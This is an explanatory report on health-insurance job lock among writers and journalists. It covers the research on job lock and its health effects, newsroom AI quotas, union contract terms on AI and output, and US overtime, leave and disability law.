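Changes in the law offer a better test, because they give people a new source of insurance that they didn't choose. The evidence here is mixed too. EconoFact's *Does Increased Access to Medicaid Stimulate Job Mobility?* (2017) cites research in which COBRA increased departures by 12% to 15%, but Chute and Wunnava see little evidence that it reduced job lock much. Both could be right, since an increase of that size would still leave many people locked in. COBRA lets people keep their employer's plan after they leave, but it doesn't make the plan affordable.

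EconoFact also reports that fathers changed jobs more often when their children qualified for public insurance, and that unmarried women did so when they could get Medicaid. When Tennessee removed many people from public insurance in 2005, employment rose compared with other southern states, which suggests that some people took jobs to get insured. But researchers found no effect of Medicaid on employment or earnings in Oregon, which used a lottery in 2008 to decide who could apply for the program.

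A lottery is the strongest of these designs because chance decides who gets the insurance. EconoFact suggests that the recession may have hidden an effect, since people can't easily change their working lives when employers aren't hiring. The lottery study also tested something slightly different from job lock: whether people with low incomes worked less or earned less. Neither measure would detect someone moving from one newspaper to another at the same salary.

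### The parents who stayed for their children

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a part of the ACA that made employer insurance more valuable. Before the ACA, insurers typically stopped covering employees' children at 19. The law made them continue until the child turned 26. Some employers extended coverage to the end of that calendar year, so a child born in January could get almost a year more coverage than one born a month earlier, in December.

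Hannah Bae, Katherine Meckel and Maggie Shi used insurance claims from 2000 to 2012 to compare parents of children born in December with parents of children born in January. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a difference in how long they keep their jobs is probably due to the insurance. Ganigara (2024), writing for the University of Chicago, reports that one more year of eligibility led 1.8% of parents to stay in a job they would otherwise have left. The effect was larger for parents aged 55 or over and for those whose child had needed hospital treatment.

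The 1.8% figure is much lower than Gallup's 24%, but it measures only the effect of one extra year of insurance for an adult child, while the parent's own insurance stayed the same. An editor with a chronic illness has much more to lose by leaving a job. The result also shows that a law can both help families and increase job lock if it improves insurance only for people who stay employed.

### Saying it and doing it

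When workers say they stay in a job for the health insurance, it is hard to separate that motive from their other reasons for staying. An editor who tells Gallup that she stays for the insurance may also have a mortgage, a sick parent and no other offers, so she might stay even if she were given free insurance. Economists try to measure how many people would leave if their insurance didn't depend on their job, and that number can be much smaller than the number who report job lock.

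The two kinds of figure also count different things. Madrian estimates that without job lock, 16 of every 100 insured workers would leave their jobs in a year, and 12 actually do, so job lock keeps four from leaving each year. Gallup counts everyone who feels locked in at one moment, including people who have felt that way for years. If four more workers in every 100 became locked in each year and each stayed that way for six years, 24 would be locked in at any one time. The six years are hypothetical, but the example shows that 24% of workers can report job lock while yearly resignations fall by only a few per hundred workers.

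Neither figure is specific to writers, because Gallup doesn't report job lock by occupation and none of these economists studied publishing separately. A staff writer whose main alternative is freelancing has more reason than most to worry about losing insurance, unless they can join a spouse's good employer plan.

### Subsidies, or insurance that workers own?

Maese argues for restoring the enhanced ACA subsidies, especially for middle-income workers who don't qualify for help and can't keep up with rising costs. Larry Levitt of KFF told Michigan Public that the subsidies' expiry has helped keep workers in jobs they might otherwise quit. If people stay because other coverage costs too much, making it cheaper should let some of them leave. Chute and Wunnava's results support this. They found that access to a partner's insurance, which is usually affordable, greatly increased voluntary job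 changes.

Subsidies on the 2021 scale would only partly close the gap for the editor with a chronic illness. With an income of $63,000, she would pay $888 a month in premium and deductible instead of $1,067, still nearly three times the $302 she pays at work. The subsidies would help a 60-year-old much more. Taxpayers would have to fund them, and Congress could let them lapse again. Someone who left a job in 2024 to freelance, counting on the subsidy, may have lost it less than two years later.

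Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that job lock is real but blames the tax system. An employer's contribution to health insurance is tax-free, while wages are taxed. If an employer paid $8,132 as wages instead of insurance, a worker paying 12% in federal income tax and 7.65% in payroll tax would keep about $6,530. Cannon says Congress has in effect penalised workers for a century unless they accept "health insurance that disappears when your job does". He wants people to control that money, partly through larger tax-free health savings accounts, and buy a plan that stays with them when they change jobs.

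If the editor had her own plan, she could keep her doctors when she changed jobs and avoid both the enrolment deadlines and a new deductible in the middle of the year. But employers' plans spread costs between young and old, which equal cash payments would not do. If every worker got the average premium of $9,804 in cash, a 25-year-old could buy the benchmark plan and have about $3,900 left over, while a 60-year-old would be about $6,100 short. Employers could give older staff more, and some already do through a tax-free arrangement that reimburses workers for plans they buy themselves.

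An editor who buys her own plan with her employer's contribution keeps the plan when she quits, but she loses the contribution and has to pay the whole premium, much as she would under COBRA. To cover the large increase in her costs, she would need savings, a new employer that contributes, or a subsidy.

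## What happens to workers who stay because they cannot afford to leave?

An editor who stays in a job for its insurance avoids the cost of COBRA or a marketplace plan, but she still has to meet the quota. Researchers have studied how heavy workloads, long hours and job lock relate to health, each in different groups, such as European employees, parents of insured children and Americans close to retirement. None of these researchers followed writers who face both AI-related targets and job lock, so any conclusion about those writers is an inference from other people's experience.

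### High demands and little control

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed that work is most harmful when it combines high demands, such as a heavy workload and time pressure, with little control. Researchers call this combination **job strain**. Control means having a say in how to do the work and a chance to use one's skills. *The Demand–Control Model as a Predictor of Depressive Symptoms* describes the model's four types of job, and the table adds invented examples from writing.

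| Type of job | Demands | Control | Predicted health risk | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High strain | High | Low | Highest | Reporter who must file eight AI-drafted stories a shift on topics an editor assigns |
| Active | High | High | Intermediate | Investigative reporter on a deadline who chose the story |
| Passive | Low | Low | Intermediate | Assistant who formats event listings |
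| Low strain | Low | High | Lowest | Columnist with one piece a week |

In Karasek's demand-control model, a rising quota increases demands, and the writer loses some control if the employer also decides that software will write the first draft. Normally she could object or look for another job, but both are risky if she depends on the employer's insurance. Karasek's idea of control doesn't include the freedom to leave, so applying the model to job lock extends it slightly. Under the same model, extra work should be less harmful when people choose it, as many employees did at the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye studied.

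People in high-strain jobs are more likely to become depressed. *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression* (Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that their risk was 1.77 times that of other workers. *Psychosocial working conditions and the risk of diagnosed depression*, a Swedish study, reports a figure of only 1.27 for datasets that used hospital diagnoses. Hospital records miss many people with milder depression, which may explain part of the difference.

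The link with heart disease is weaker. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, combined 21 studies and found a 14% higher risk among people with job strain. If 20 in every 1,000 workers would otherwise develop heart disease over some period, a 14% increase would make it about 23. The increase was 18% when workers described their own jobs. When researchers estimated strain from a person's occupation, it was 6%, which could be due to chance. Unhappy or unwell people may describe their jobs more harshly, but occupational averages hide differences between good and bad newsrooms. Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence of a causal effect is limited and that any true effect is probably small.

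The pooled study also questions whether job strain, the combination of high demands and low control, is especially harmful, as the model claims. In its results, high demands alone went with a 3% higher risk of heart disease and low control with a 10% higher risk. These add up to 13%, almost the same as the 14% for job strain. The Swedish study also cites evidence that low control matters more than high demands for depression. If so, an employer that takes decisions away from its writers may harm them even if it never raises the quota.

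### Working 55 hours or more a week

The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimate that working 55 or more hours a week caused 745,194 deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2016. That year, 488 million people worked such hours. In *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) calculated the death toll by taking the extra risk from reviews of earlier studies and applying it to the number of people who worked those hours in each country.

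The table gives risks relative to those of working 35 to 40 hours a week, so 1.17 means a 17% higher risk. The last column shows where the invented writing teams from the workload formula would fall.

| Hours per week | Heart disease | Stroke | Evidence of harm | Invented team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–48 | 0.99 | 1.04 | Inadequate | Seven writers, one away: 43.3 hours |
| 49–54 | 1.01 | 1.13 | Inadequate for heart disease, limited for stroke | Five writers: 50 hours |
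| 55 or more | 1.17 | 1.35 | Sufficient, according to the WHO and ILO's experts | Five writers, more checking: 60 hours |

A writer whose week grows from 40 hours to 50 is therefore below the level at which the experts found sufficient evidence of harm. If she has to spend another hour checking each piece, her hours rise well above it. These studies also provide little evidence about the effects of working long hours for only a few months. For deaths in 2016, Pega and colleagues looked at hours worked between 2001 and 2010, because they assumed that the damage takes about ten years to appear. Employers haven't used generative AI long enough for anyone to measure such an effect.

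The estimated number of deaths also depends on how Pega and colleagues classified people whose hours changed. They used the longest hours from the ten-year period. When they used the most common hours instead, the estimate fell substantially.

*Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (Rugulies, 2024) describes a dispute over whether the heart disease risk applies to everyone. Rugulies co-authored the WHO and ILO estimates. Critics led by Mika Kivimäki argued that the evidence was insufficient and that the harm might be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position. A Danish study of 145,861 workers fits their argument. It found no clear increase in heart disease among people who worked more than 48 hours a week, but a 27% higher risk among those of low socioeconomic position, a group that probably doesn't include most staff writers. Another Danish study found no overall increase in strokes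 among people who worked long hours, though strokes caused by bleeding were more common.

In April 2026 the ILO published a wider estimate of 840,088 deaths a year from five risks, as Fortune (2026) reports. The British Safety Council lists the risks as job strain, too little reward for effort, job insecurity, long hours, and bullying and harassment. The total is only 13% higher than the 2016 estimate for long hours alone, so the ILO must have used different data or assumptions. The two figures shouldn't be added together. The ILO also seems to treat the link between job strain and heart disease as causal, which Bonde and colleagues consider unproven.

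### Are people with job lock less healthy?

Tiffany Lemon, an epidemiologist at Arizona State University, and three colleagues studied parents who keep a job for a child's insurance. Their paper, *Associations Between Dependent-Related Job Lock And Adult Mental And Physical Health*, appeared in *Health Affairs* in November 2025. It uses responses to the National Survey of Children's Health from 2016 to 2023. Among families whose children had insurance through an employer, 8.9% reported this kind of job lock.

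The share was about 5% for parents of healthy children and 10% for parents of children with special healthcare needs, such as kidney disease, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). It was 23.1% when those needs included emotional, behavioural or developmental problems. Public insurance could in theory allow many of these parents to leave their jobs. In an interview for Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* (2025), Lemon suggested that they worry about longer waits and about losing specialists who know their child.

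Parents with job lock reported worse health. About 11% rated their mental health as poor or fair, compared with 4% of other parents. Depending on the child's needs, job lock itself was associated with an increase of 4.5 to 7.1 percentage points in the share of parents reporting poor or fair mental health, and 3.7 to 4.3 points for physical health. Among parents with job lock whose child had emotional, behavioural or developmental problems, 16% reported poor or fair mental health, compared with 3.6% of parents without job lock whose children were healthy, but that gap also includes the strain of a child's illness.

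Each parent answered at a single point in time, so the study can't show whether job lock or poor health came first. Rob Lott, the interviewer, pointed out that parents in poor health may feel locked in because they need care themselves, and Lemon agreed. Lemon and colleagues also compared parents by their children's health, not by how demanding their jobs were. This doesn't separate parents who have pleasant jobs and no wish to leave from parents with impossible quotas, so some of the harm may come from the job itself rather than from being unable to leave it.

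In the report on Gallup's survey, Maese also cited research linking job lock to lower life satisfaction and more injuries at work. Those studies are about older people who want to retire or stop working, not mid-career workers who want a different job.

*Job Lock, Work, and Psychological Well-being in the United States* (Fisher, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) is Gallup's source for its claim about life satisfaction. The study used two samples of Americans aged 62 to 65 and followed up two years later. Those who had kept working because they needed the money were less satisfied with their lives, but results for those who had stayed for health insurance were mixed across the two samples. The study therefore supports Gallup's claim better for job lock in general than for job lock due to health insurance, the kind Gallup was measuring.

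McFalls, Ryan and colleagues, in *Effects of job lock and work arrangements on the incidence of occupational injuries* (2026), followed older Americans from 2010 to 2022 and compared job lock in one round of interviews with injuries reported in the next. Among workers aged 55 to 64, those who couldn't afford to retire had a 48% higher injury rate, and the result was similar for those who needed their job's insurance. The average in this age group was about 52 injuries a year per 1,000 workers.

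It is unclear whether job lock affects injury rates after 65, when most Americans can get Medicare. *A Study of Work-Related Injuries among Older Medicare Enrollees* (McFalls, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated that people over 65 with job lock had an injury rate 13% lower than others their age. With two more years of data, the estimate changed to 29% higher. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. Writers also face different injury risks from people who lift boxes or drive vans, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about newsrooms.

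### Burnout among journalists

Journalists reported widespread burnout before Reach and McClatchy introduced their AI rewriting tools. In a 2023 survey by the Reynolds Journalism Institute and the research firm SmithGeiger, 80% said they experienced burnout and 20% had left journalism or planned to leave because of it. *Newsroom burnout* (Raškauskaitė, 2025) reports that journalists and managers agreed that the biggest problem for journalism was having to do more with less. The survey relied on self-reports, not medical diagnoses, and it can't show whether AI has since made burnout better or worse.

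Juno Ogle said her burnout began with staff cuts at a Kansas newspaper. She later became the only full-time reporter at the *Silver City Daily Press* in New Mexico, where she covered several towns, school districts and a university. She felt she was losing her "ability to really care" about her stories, but she stayed out of duty to the community, which had nobody else to do the work. A sense of duty can keep a reporter in a job as effectively as the need for insurance, and Gallup's figures wouldn't include it.

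Janice Turi had a decade of experience when she quit, and editors had responded to her good work by giving her more of it. She was then unable to work full-time for about a year and a half. Someone who depends on a monthly pay cheque and an employer's health plan would find it very hard to take a break that long, so people with job lock may recover later or not at all.

Raškauskaitė also cites a 2024 study of American local television newsrooms by Carey Higgins-Dobney, in which heavy workloads and little room for creativity made burnout worse. People who controlled their work, from choosing the story to the final edit, were more satisfied, which agrees with the research on job control. Journalists in the 2023 survey also wanted more say in how they work, more flexible hours and regular reviews of workload.

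### Working to a quota with a chronic illness

For someone with a chronic illness, the job that pays for treatment can also make the illness harder to manage. In Gallup's survey, 36% of workers with an immune-compromising condition reported job lock, as did 35% of those with depression and 33% of those with anxiety. Depression could be why a worker needs the insurance, a result of a bad job, or both.

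Suppose a writer has to produce five pieces a week at 4 hours each and also has 10 hours of fixed work, for a total of 30 hours. Illness keeps her off work one week in every four, but her employer doesn't lower the monthly quota, so she has to produce 20 pieces in three weeks and work 36.7 hours in each. If the employer has doubled the weekly quota to ten, a healthy colleague works 50 hours a week, while she has to work 63.3 hours in each of her three good weeks. AI would have given her time to recover if the quota had stayed at five.

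How much this harms her depends on the illness. Bonde and colleagues note that researchers have linked job strain to high blood pressure, smoking, obesity and lack of exercise, all of which matter to someone with heart disease or diabetes. Long hours may also leave less time for sleep and medical appointments. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation*, a 2026 review, examines how prolonged work stress may disturb the immune system. These are plausible reasons for concern, but most studies of job strain and long hours have looked at who becomes ill rather than at how people with an existing illness fare.

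If an ill worker misses her target and loses her job, she loses her salary and her employer's contribution to her insurance at the same time. Disability and leave law may entitle her to time off or changes to her work, but to ask for them she usually has to tell her employer that she is ill. If she works through a bad week to protect her insurance, her health may get worse and she may need more care.

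A therapist named Neidich faced a similar choice. She also had a full-time technology job that provided her insurance. After a complicated pregnancy ended in a miscarriage in 2019, she realised that the job's stress was harming her, according to Well+Good's *Thousands of Americans Are Stuck in Toxic Jobs and Marriages*. She could stay and risk burnout, or cut her hours and pay more for a plan that covered less. She was afraid to lose the insurance because she wanted another child.

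Finding an alternative also takes energy that a sick, overworked person may not have. In *What happens when you can't leave a job because of health insurance?* (Burrell, 2025), Lemon said that comparing insurance options becomes a "huge burden" for people already in difficult circumstances. She suggested asking a benefits office or an insurance adviser for help, since people often have more choices than they realise.

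### Why staying is only partly safe

Doing what the employer asks doesn't guarantee that the job will last. Noella Williams's agency required her to use ChatGPT and later laid her off, and "Benjamin Miller" edited AI copy for a few months before losing the job. Neither case shows that refusing would have been safer. But a writer who stays for the insurance is counting on having it for years, and the risk of a layoff adds up over that time. If that risk is 30% a year, as in the earlier invented example, she has only a 34% chance of still having the job after three years.

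The uncertainty may itself be harmful. *The Effects of Job Insecurity on Psychological Well-Being and Work Engagement* cites research linking job insecurity to worse physical and mental health. Several problems at once may be worse than one. In *Exploring exposure to multiple psychosocial work factors*, workers who reported more of four adverse working conditions were more likely to develop depression and to take long sick leave. A writer in a shrinking newsroom can easily have a heavy workload, little control and an insecure job at once.

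People who depend on a job also have more to lose by complaining about it. Around 2021, the American Press Institute described newsroom managers who could not afford to quit and were "battling extreme burnout in silence". The former managing editor who wrote the article had caught Rocky Mountain spotted fever while still in the job and hid it from colleagues to spare them another worry, not out of fear of dismissal.

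If the writers who struggle most keep quiet, an employer may conclude the quota is reasonable. At Birmingham Live, the editor lowered the target of eight stories a shift after the newsroom complained. A reporter who needs the insurance might be afraid to make that complaint alone. Signing a letter with 30 colleagues is less risky. Union members at the *Sacramento Bee* did this when they withheld their bylines.

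## What protection do contracts and the law give against rising quotas?

No general American statute limits how many articles an employer can demand from a writer, so the strongest protections are in union contracts, which most writers don't have. Reporters at the *Sacramento Bee*, for example, could take their names off AI-generated stories because their union contract gave them that right.

### The contract in Washington State and Idaho

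At the end of June 2026, journalists at the *Idaho Statesman* and McClatchy's four Washington papers ratified a three-year contract. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) lists its terms on AI and output:

- McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff, cut their pay or reduce their hours.
- AI may not do union members' work without their direct control.
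- A person must review anything AI generates before it runs, and McClatchy must tell readers when it has used AI.
- Nobody has to rely on AI as a source of fact.
- McClatchy may not discipline members for a chatbot's mistakes or use AI to impersonate them.
- Performance reviews may not include mandatory production quotas.

The discipline rule matters most to reporters who check machine drafts. It's unclear whether the rule protects a reviewer who misses an error, since a manager could blame the reviewer rather than the chatbot.

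The quota rule was a key demand, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). During the talks, the same labour news site reported in *Collectively bargaining the future of local journalism* (2025) that the journalists wanted to end story quotas. That suggests some of the five papers had them, though the article gives no numbers. The union says the new rule keeps quotas out of performance reviews. An editor could perhaps still ask for a story a day, but a reporter who missed the target should not get a worse rating for it.

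The *Bee*'s contract, which members ratified in February 2026, has a weaker rule on layoffs. Ariane Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that under the contract, introducing AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs, and that this word gives the company a lot of leeway. A publisher that loses readers to AI search summaries could lay off reporters to save money, fill the gaps with machine-made versions of old stories, and then argue that lost revenue caused the layoffs and AI came in only afterwards. The Idaho terms are harder to get around because they also restrict what AI may do once people have left.

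Other contracts make shorter, stronger promises. The two-year contract at the *Sun Sentinel* in Florida bars job losses due to AI, according to The NewsGuild's *Sun Sentinel journalists ratify historic first contract*. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ABC News has agreed not to lay off current employees because of generative AI. Unions would still have to prove why someone lost a job, and ABC's promise doesn't cover people it hires later. Politico's union contract requires higher severance pay when a layoff is related to AI, which helps those who lose their jobs but also gives the employer a reason to attribute the layoff to something else.

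### Do any contracts limit output?

A few contracts offer some protection, though mostly in general terms. The contract at *The Modesto Bee*, a McClatchy paper in California, forbids any "unreasonable volume of work" but also entitles the publisher to "reasonable productivity" for the hours it pays for (Pacific Media Workers Guild, 2024). It gives no number for either. If the two sides disagreed about a quota, an arbitrator would have to decide, probably by looking at what reporters there used to produce and how long the work takes.

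*Sports Illustrated*'s first union contract was more detailed. Output standards used in discipline had to be "reasonably attainable by a skilled employee in a particular job" and within that person's control. The Fine Print's *Unions Target Newsroom Metrics and Quotas*, which quotes the clause, describes it as a ban on punishing staff over production quotas, but it would still allow discipline over quotas that met those conditions. Managers could not use traffic as a sign of poor performance at all.

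At the legal news service Law360, the first contract stopped the company from bringing back "onerous daily story quotas", according to The NewsGuild of New York's *Law360 Union Statement on Unanimous Contract Ratification*. Carpenter Media, which owns *The Daily Herald* in Everett, Washington, tried to make raises conditional on two to three times as many stories per day. The journalists asked subscribers for support, threatened a boycott and won a guaranteed raise of 2% a year, according to The NewsGuild's *Everett Herald journalists ratify first contract*.

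| Contract | Protection against high output targets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Idaho, McClatchy | No mandatory quotas in performance reviews | Informal targets |
| *Modesto Bee*, McClatchy | No "unreasonable volume of work" | How much is unreasonable |
| *Sports Illustrated*, first contract | Standards used in discipline must be attainable | Any quota a skilled person can meet |
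| Law360, first contract | No return to "onerous" daily quotas | Lighter quotas |
| *Daily Herald*, Everett | Raises don't depend on output; no story quota in the contract | Whether managers may set one later |

None of these terms sets a maximum number of pieces or a minimum number of staff. The Modesto contract instead makes the company the sole judge of how many employees it needs. In the hypothetical team of five writers who have to produce 50 pieces a week, one of the other terms might protect a writer who finishes eight pieces instead of ten, but it would not add a sixth writer to the team.

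The Modesto contract also limits traffic targets. "Audience growth" counts for 20% of a reporter's annual rating, but a page-view goal can be part of that rating only if the reporter agrees to it. A reporter who thinks another goal is unfair can appeal to the editor, whose decision is final and can't be taken to arbitration.

### Notice clauses, grievances and bylines

Many newspaper unions have a right to advance notice of new technology, normally 30 days, Mills Rodrigo reports. Newer contracts explicitly extend this right to AI. Law360's 2024 agreement requires 30 days' notice of "materially new or expanded uses", according to The NewsGuild's *Law360 bargaining team celebrates a late-night contract agreement*. Slate's contract requires the magazine to give notice and details before introducing any generative AI tool for editorial work, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East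 Members at Slate Unanimously Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026).

Advance notice gives a union time to object, but rarely the power to block a change. At Modesto, the notice clause applies only when a change requires "substantial retraining" or reduces employment opportunities, and it expressly leaves the publisher free to install the technology. McClatchy could argue that its content scaling agent (CSA) meets neither condition, since the tool is simple to use and the company denied that it was replacing reporters.

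If a grievance fails, the union can go to arbitration, but this can be slow. The Modesto contract allows 35 days for each of eight steps: the union's complaint, the first meeting, the reply, the appeal, the second meeting, the second reply, the request for arbitration and the attempt to agree on an arbitrator. If both sides use all their time, 280 days pass before an arbitrator hears the case. The reporters would normally have to work to the disputed quota in the meantime. A union that misses a deadline loses the claim, and the losing side pays the arbitrator.

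Politico's union won an arbitration case over the AI terms in its contract, which required managers to give notice and negotiate before using AI in ways that meaningfully affected members' duties. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the union, said in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* that Politico had ignored this requirement twice, first with AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and then with a tool that generated reports for subscribers. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give 60 days' notice and by publishing AI material without enough human oversight. The ruling is good evidence that arbitrators will enforce specific AI clauses, but it came more than a year after the convention and concerned notice and accuracy, not workload.

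Tech workers at *The New York Times* filed a grievance accusing the company of using AI to monitor their performance. Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms* quotes Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer and union official, comparing this to "an arbitrary story quota for journalists". A *Times* spokesperson objected to the union's account.

Workers usually can't strike over a quota while a contract is in force. The Modesto agreement bans strikes and slowdowns during its term and lets the publisher dismiss anyone who takes part. Withholding a byline is safer, because the same agreement allows it if the reporter protests in advance and has a professional reason. The reporter may still have to check the copy, though, so a byline protest protects their reputation without reducing their hours.

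Refusing a byline can also hurt a reporter's page views, which managers track. Bryan Clark, then an opinion writer at the *Statesman*, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that colleagues who refused bylines on AI stories feared falling behind on this measure. The contract that eight workers at the *Centre Daily Times* won in August partly addresses this problem by letting them withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without a penalty.

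### What the contracts achieved when layoffs came

In September, about ten weeks after the Washington and Idaho papers got their contract, McClatchy cut ten union members in Idaho and seven positions in Washington. The contract forbids replacing workers with AI, but that did not prevent the layoffs, which McClatchy attributed to poor results from its spending on local news.

To win a case, the union would probably need to show that AI now does the work laid-off members used to do. Its claim would be much stronger if the Tacoma paper began publishing machine-written reports of council meetings than if it just stopped covering city hall, since in that case AI would have replaced nobody. These terms may therefore limit how McClatchy fills the gaps more than they protect jobs.

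Journalists at the Californian non-profit CalMatters and its sister site The Markup ratified their first contract, which included AI safeguards, and layoffs followed within days, according to The NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*.

Older clauses about severance and notice help more once an employer has decided to cut jobs. At *The Modesto Bee*, a laid-off employee gets four weeks' notice and two weeks' pay for each year of service, up to 26 weeks. Someone with eight years at the paper and a salary of $52,000 would get $16,000. The Everett contract, which pays one week per year, would give the same person $8,000. The Modesto contract also has a rehiring rule, which doesn't mention software. For a year after a layoff, the paper must offer a vacated job to the qualified person who lost it before hiring anyone else.

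The Modesto contract also lets McClatchy use employees of its other papers for work the local union covers. Because McClatchy's journalists belong to several regional unions rather than one, a limit in one newsroom may lead managers to move work to another with weaker terms.

### Why employers resist these terms

The main reason employers give for keeping AI commitments out of contracts is that the technology changes too fast. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up", and that this made commitments in a multi-year contract unwise. *The New York Times* already has a policy requiring human guidance and review of generative AI in its newsroom, but its managers want to keep the policy out of the contract so they can change it.

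Unions worry about that flexibility because a company can rewrite a policy on its own and an arbitrator can't enforce it. ProPublica's staff went on strike for a day in April 2026, partly over AI. Poynter (2026) reports that they also wanted rules for layoffs, although the organisation had never laid anyone off.

Evans has a point about detailed rules, since a clause written in 2023 for a chatbot that suggests headlines may fit badly with an agent that drafts whole stories. But a contract can leave room for change. ABC News meets its union twice a year to discuss AI, and Law360 has a joint committee. The argument is weaker against workload limits, because an employer can measure how long staff need to check what they publish, however fast the software develops.

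Some managers want to keep output and traffic as measures of performance. BuzzFeed News's union said managers spent about a year arguing that writers have some control over traffic, and once said they wanted to be able to fire people who drew too little of it. BuzzFeed called the union's account of the company's resistance inaccurate.

### The duty to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act requires American employers with unionized staff to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. Workload counts as a working condition, so an employer generally can't impose a new quota without bargaining over it first. The employer doesn't have to agree to the union's terms, and if negotiations reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually put its final offer into effect.

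A union can also give up this right in a contract. While the Modesto contract is in force, neither side has to bargain over anything it doesn't specifically cover. The contract's clause on unreasonable work is vague, but without it the union would have little basis for challenging a quota before the contract expired.

The law treats layoffs differently from quotas. An employer may be able to make some business decisions without bargaining, such as closing part of its operation, but it normally has to bargain over the effects, including severance and the workload of the remaining staff. It must also give the union information relevant to representing workers. The Idaho union used this right to ask McClatchy about the September layoffs, and a union could use it to request quota figures, staffing plans or data on how long AI copy takes to check.

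An employer that breaks these rules commits an unfair labour practice. Employers can permanently replace workers who strike for better pay, but not those who strike over unfair labour practices. The McClatchy journalists who struck for a day in May said they were protesting against such practices, according to OPB.

Writers without a union have some protection too. If two or more employees complain together about a quota, the law generally forbids the employer to punish them. A writer who complains only about her own workload may not be protected. The law does not cover freelancers or supervisors, and many editors with power to discipline or direct staff count as supervisors. Most American employees without a contract work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for missing even an unreasonable target, unless the dismissal breaks a law.

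### Who gets overtime pay?

Federal law doesn't cap an adult's working hours, but it requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours above 40 a week. **Exempt employees**, who are usually salaried, aren't entitled to this overtime pay.

To be exempt from overtime pay, a salaried writer must normally earn at least $684 a week, or $35,568 a year, and do certain kinds of work. The usual category for writers is the "creative professional", whose main duty requires invention, imagination, originality or talent. Under federal rules, journalists can qualify if they mainly conduct investigative interviews, interpret events or write opinion columns. Reporters who just rewrite press releases or record routine public information do not qualify, and neither do those whose work the employer controls closely. In advertising agencies, the exemption covers people in the more responsible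 writing jobs, so it may not cover a junior copywriter.

A high quota can count against an employer's claim that a writer is exempt from overtime. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that reporters at the *Chinese Daily News* in California were not exempt, in part because they wrote two to four articles a day, which was too fast for sophisticated analysis. The Supreme Court later sent the case back over a separate question about class actions. By the appeals court's reasoning, a reporter who used to investigate and now mostly corrects AI rewrites may have gained a right to overtime.

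Some states set a much higher minimum salary for exemption from overtime. In 2026 it is $70,304 in California and about $80,168 in Washington. The McClatchy contract sets minimum pay of $52,000 for current staff, and Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington union, told Salish Current that many members earn less than $60,000. Those in Washington are therefore entitled to overtime under state law whatever kind of journalism they do. A colleague in Idaho on the same salary earns enough to be exempt, so their right to overtime depends on the work they do. Federal overtime law also excludes staff at local newspapers with a circulation below 4,000.

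Overtime pay can remove most of the saving from understaffing, but an employer owes nothing extra for long hours if the writers are exempt. The invented team of five writers works 50 hours a week each. At $60,000 a year for a 40-hour week, ten hours of weekly overtime would cost $22,500 a year per writer, or $112,500 for the team. Hiring two more writers would bring everyone's week below 40 hours and cost $120,000 a year in salaries, plus insurance, so paying overtime may still be slightly cheaper.

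Overtime law protects only time that someone records or can prove. The employer must pay for work it knows about or has reason to know about, even if nobody approved it in advance. If a writer checks AI copy at home but reports only 40 hours, it is hard to prove that the employer knew or should have known about the extra work. Overtime law also doesn't cover work intensity, so a writer who skips lunch to finish ten pieces in 40 hours gets no extra pay.

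### Quota laws cover warehouses, not offices

At least five states regulate production quotas in large warehouses: California, New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon. California's law, in force since 2022, was the first. It requires employers to describe each quota in writing, including what happens to a worker who misses it. Employers may not set a quota so high that workers can't take their meal and rest breaks or use the bathroom. Workers can ask for 90 days of data on their own speed.

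These laws don't cover newsrooms or marketing agencies. A similar law for writers would not cap the number of stories either, but it would make an employer like Reach put its targets in writing. It would be harder to apply than the warehouse laws because one article may take 20 minutes and another three weeks, while the boxes a warehouse counts are of roughly known size. To be useful, the law would have to require employers to count reporting and checking time as well as articles.

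### What if the worker is ill?

Workers can also take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for their own serious health condition under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act, and the employer must keep up their health insurance on the same terms. To qualify, they need a year with the employer and 1,250 hours of work, and the employer must have at least 50 employees within 75 miles. Small newsrooms may not meet the last requirement even when they belong to a national chain. Some states go further, such as California, whose leave law covers employers with as few as five employees.

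People can take this leave in separate days or weeks when their illness requires it. The hypothetical writer whose illness keeps her off work one week in four would need 13 weeks of leave a year, and federal leave would cover 12 of them.

In 2012 a federal appeals court in Chicago said that an employer may hold people to its normal standards while they are at work, but may have to adjust those standards for time on protected leave. If the employer adjusts the invented writer's quota for her leave, she owes 30 pieces over four weeks instead of 40. Her working weeks then fall from 63.3 hours to 50, the same as her healthy colleagues', but the leave law doesn't help her if 50 hours is already too many.

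The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with 15 or more employees to make reasonable accommodations, meaning changes that let a disabled person do the job, unless the change would cause undue hardship. Under 2008 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, an employer may expect the same quantity and quality of work from a disabled employee as from anyone else in the job, and it doesn't have to lower a quota as an accommodation. It does have to consider changes that would help the employee meet the quota.

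In the workload formula, an accommodation can reduce the fixed hours, F, or the time per piece, t, but the employer does not have to change Q/N. The employer might give a colleague one of her minor duties, such as formatting event listings, let her work from home, or buy software that works with a screen reader. If the use of AI has led to a quota so high that even a healthy person can barely meet it, these changes may not be enough.

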